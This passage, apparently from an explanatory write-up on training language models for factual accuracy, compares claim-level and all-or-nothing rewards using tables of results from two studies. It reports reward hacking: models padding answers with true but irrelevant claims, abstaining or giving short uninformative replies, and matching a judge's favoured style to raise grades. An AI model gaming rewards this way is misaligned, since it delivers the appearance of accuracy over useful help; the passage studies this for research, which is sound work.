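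In both cases, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

An invented group of four answers, each with eight claims, shows why the rewards could teach different things:

| False claims in the answer | Claim-level reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
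|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | +0.91 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 0.875 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.875 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.375 | −1.69 | 0 | −0.58 |

The claim-level reward makes the answers with one false claim more likely, because they score above the group's average. The all-or-nothing reward makes them less likely, but it gives them the same score as answers with five false claims. If all four answers contain an error, the all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from, while the claim-level reward still makes the better ones more likely.

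Claim-level and all-or-nothing rewards differ more when claims are linked. If a model removed the two false details about Mara Lind's prize from her biography but kept the false prize, a claim-level reward would rise, while an all-or-nothing reward would stay at zero until the model removed the prize too.

The table shows the main results for the larger model. AlpacaEval measures how often the trained model wins when a judge model compares answers to general requests.

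| Qwen3 8B | False claims in biographies | False claims on other subjects | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Claim-level reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

On subjects other than people, the two rewards reduced false claims about equally. They differed more on AlpacaEval, where the claim-level reward lowered the model's score by 12.5 points and the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by less than one. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with the claim-level reward had learned to make true but irrelevant statements and to stay general, much like the models that padded their biographies. With the smaller model, the all-or-nothing reward had a bigger advantage on false claims in biographies (46.5% against 61.1%).

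The all-or-nothing reward cut the larger model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but they contained almost as many correct claims as before (8.6 instead of 8.8). On short questions about obscure facts, the model learned to say that it didn't know in 55% of cases, and its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The reward treats such a reply as free of errors, so a model can also exploit it easily. When Chen and colleagues only weakly penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, it gave short, uninformative answers.

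The two rewards also differ in whether the judge reads the whole answer and in what it looks for, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the all-or-nothing rule. An invented detail that no document mentions fails under the claim-level reward, where the judge looks for support, but passes under the other, where it looks for contradictions.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested variants of the reward. When the judge still read the whole answer but graded it from 0 to 10, the model learned to raise its grade by matching the style the judge favored. This is the best evidence that a yes-or-no reward helps. Another variant, which gave full reward if more than half of the claims had support, also reduced the quality of answers. That rule accepts answers with many false claims, so an all-or-nothing reward based on claims remains untested here.

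A later comparison found almost no difference between the two rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used both as baselines for a training method of their own, and scored the results with VeriScore's F1@K, averaged over five sets of prompts:

| Model | Before training | Claim-level reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
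| Qwen3 8B | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |

Each reward did better for two of the four models, never by more than 0.7 points. The different measures might explain this, since Chen and colleagues reported the share of false claims, which a model can lower by writing less, while F1@K also counts how many true claims remain. In Luo and colleagues' results, training Qwen3 8B to abstain lowered its score from 65.6% to 30.2%, because an answer without a true claim scores zero.

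But the measure can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward would also have raised F1@K on biographies, from roughly 28% to 38% with a target of 32, judging by the claim counts they published. Luo and colleagues found almost no change on biographies for the same model, from 39.9% to 40.1%. Differences in how the two groups trained the models probably matter more, and Luo and colleagues may have put less effort into tuning rewards they used only as baselines.
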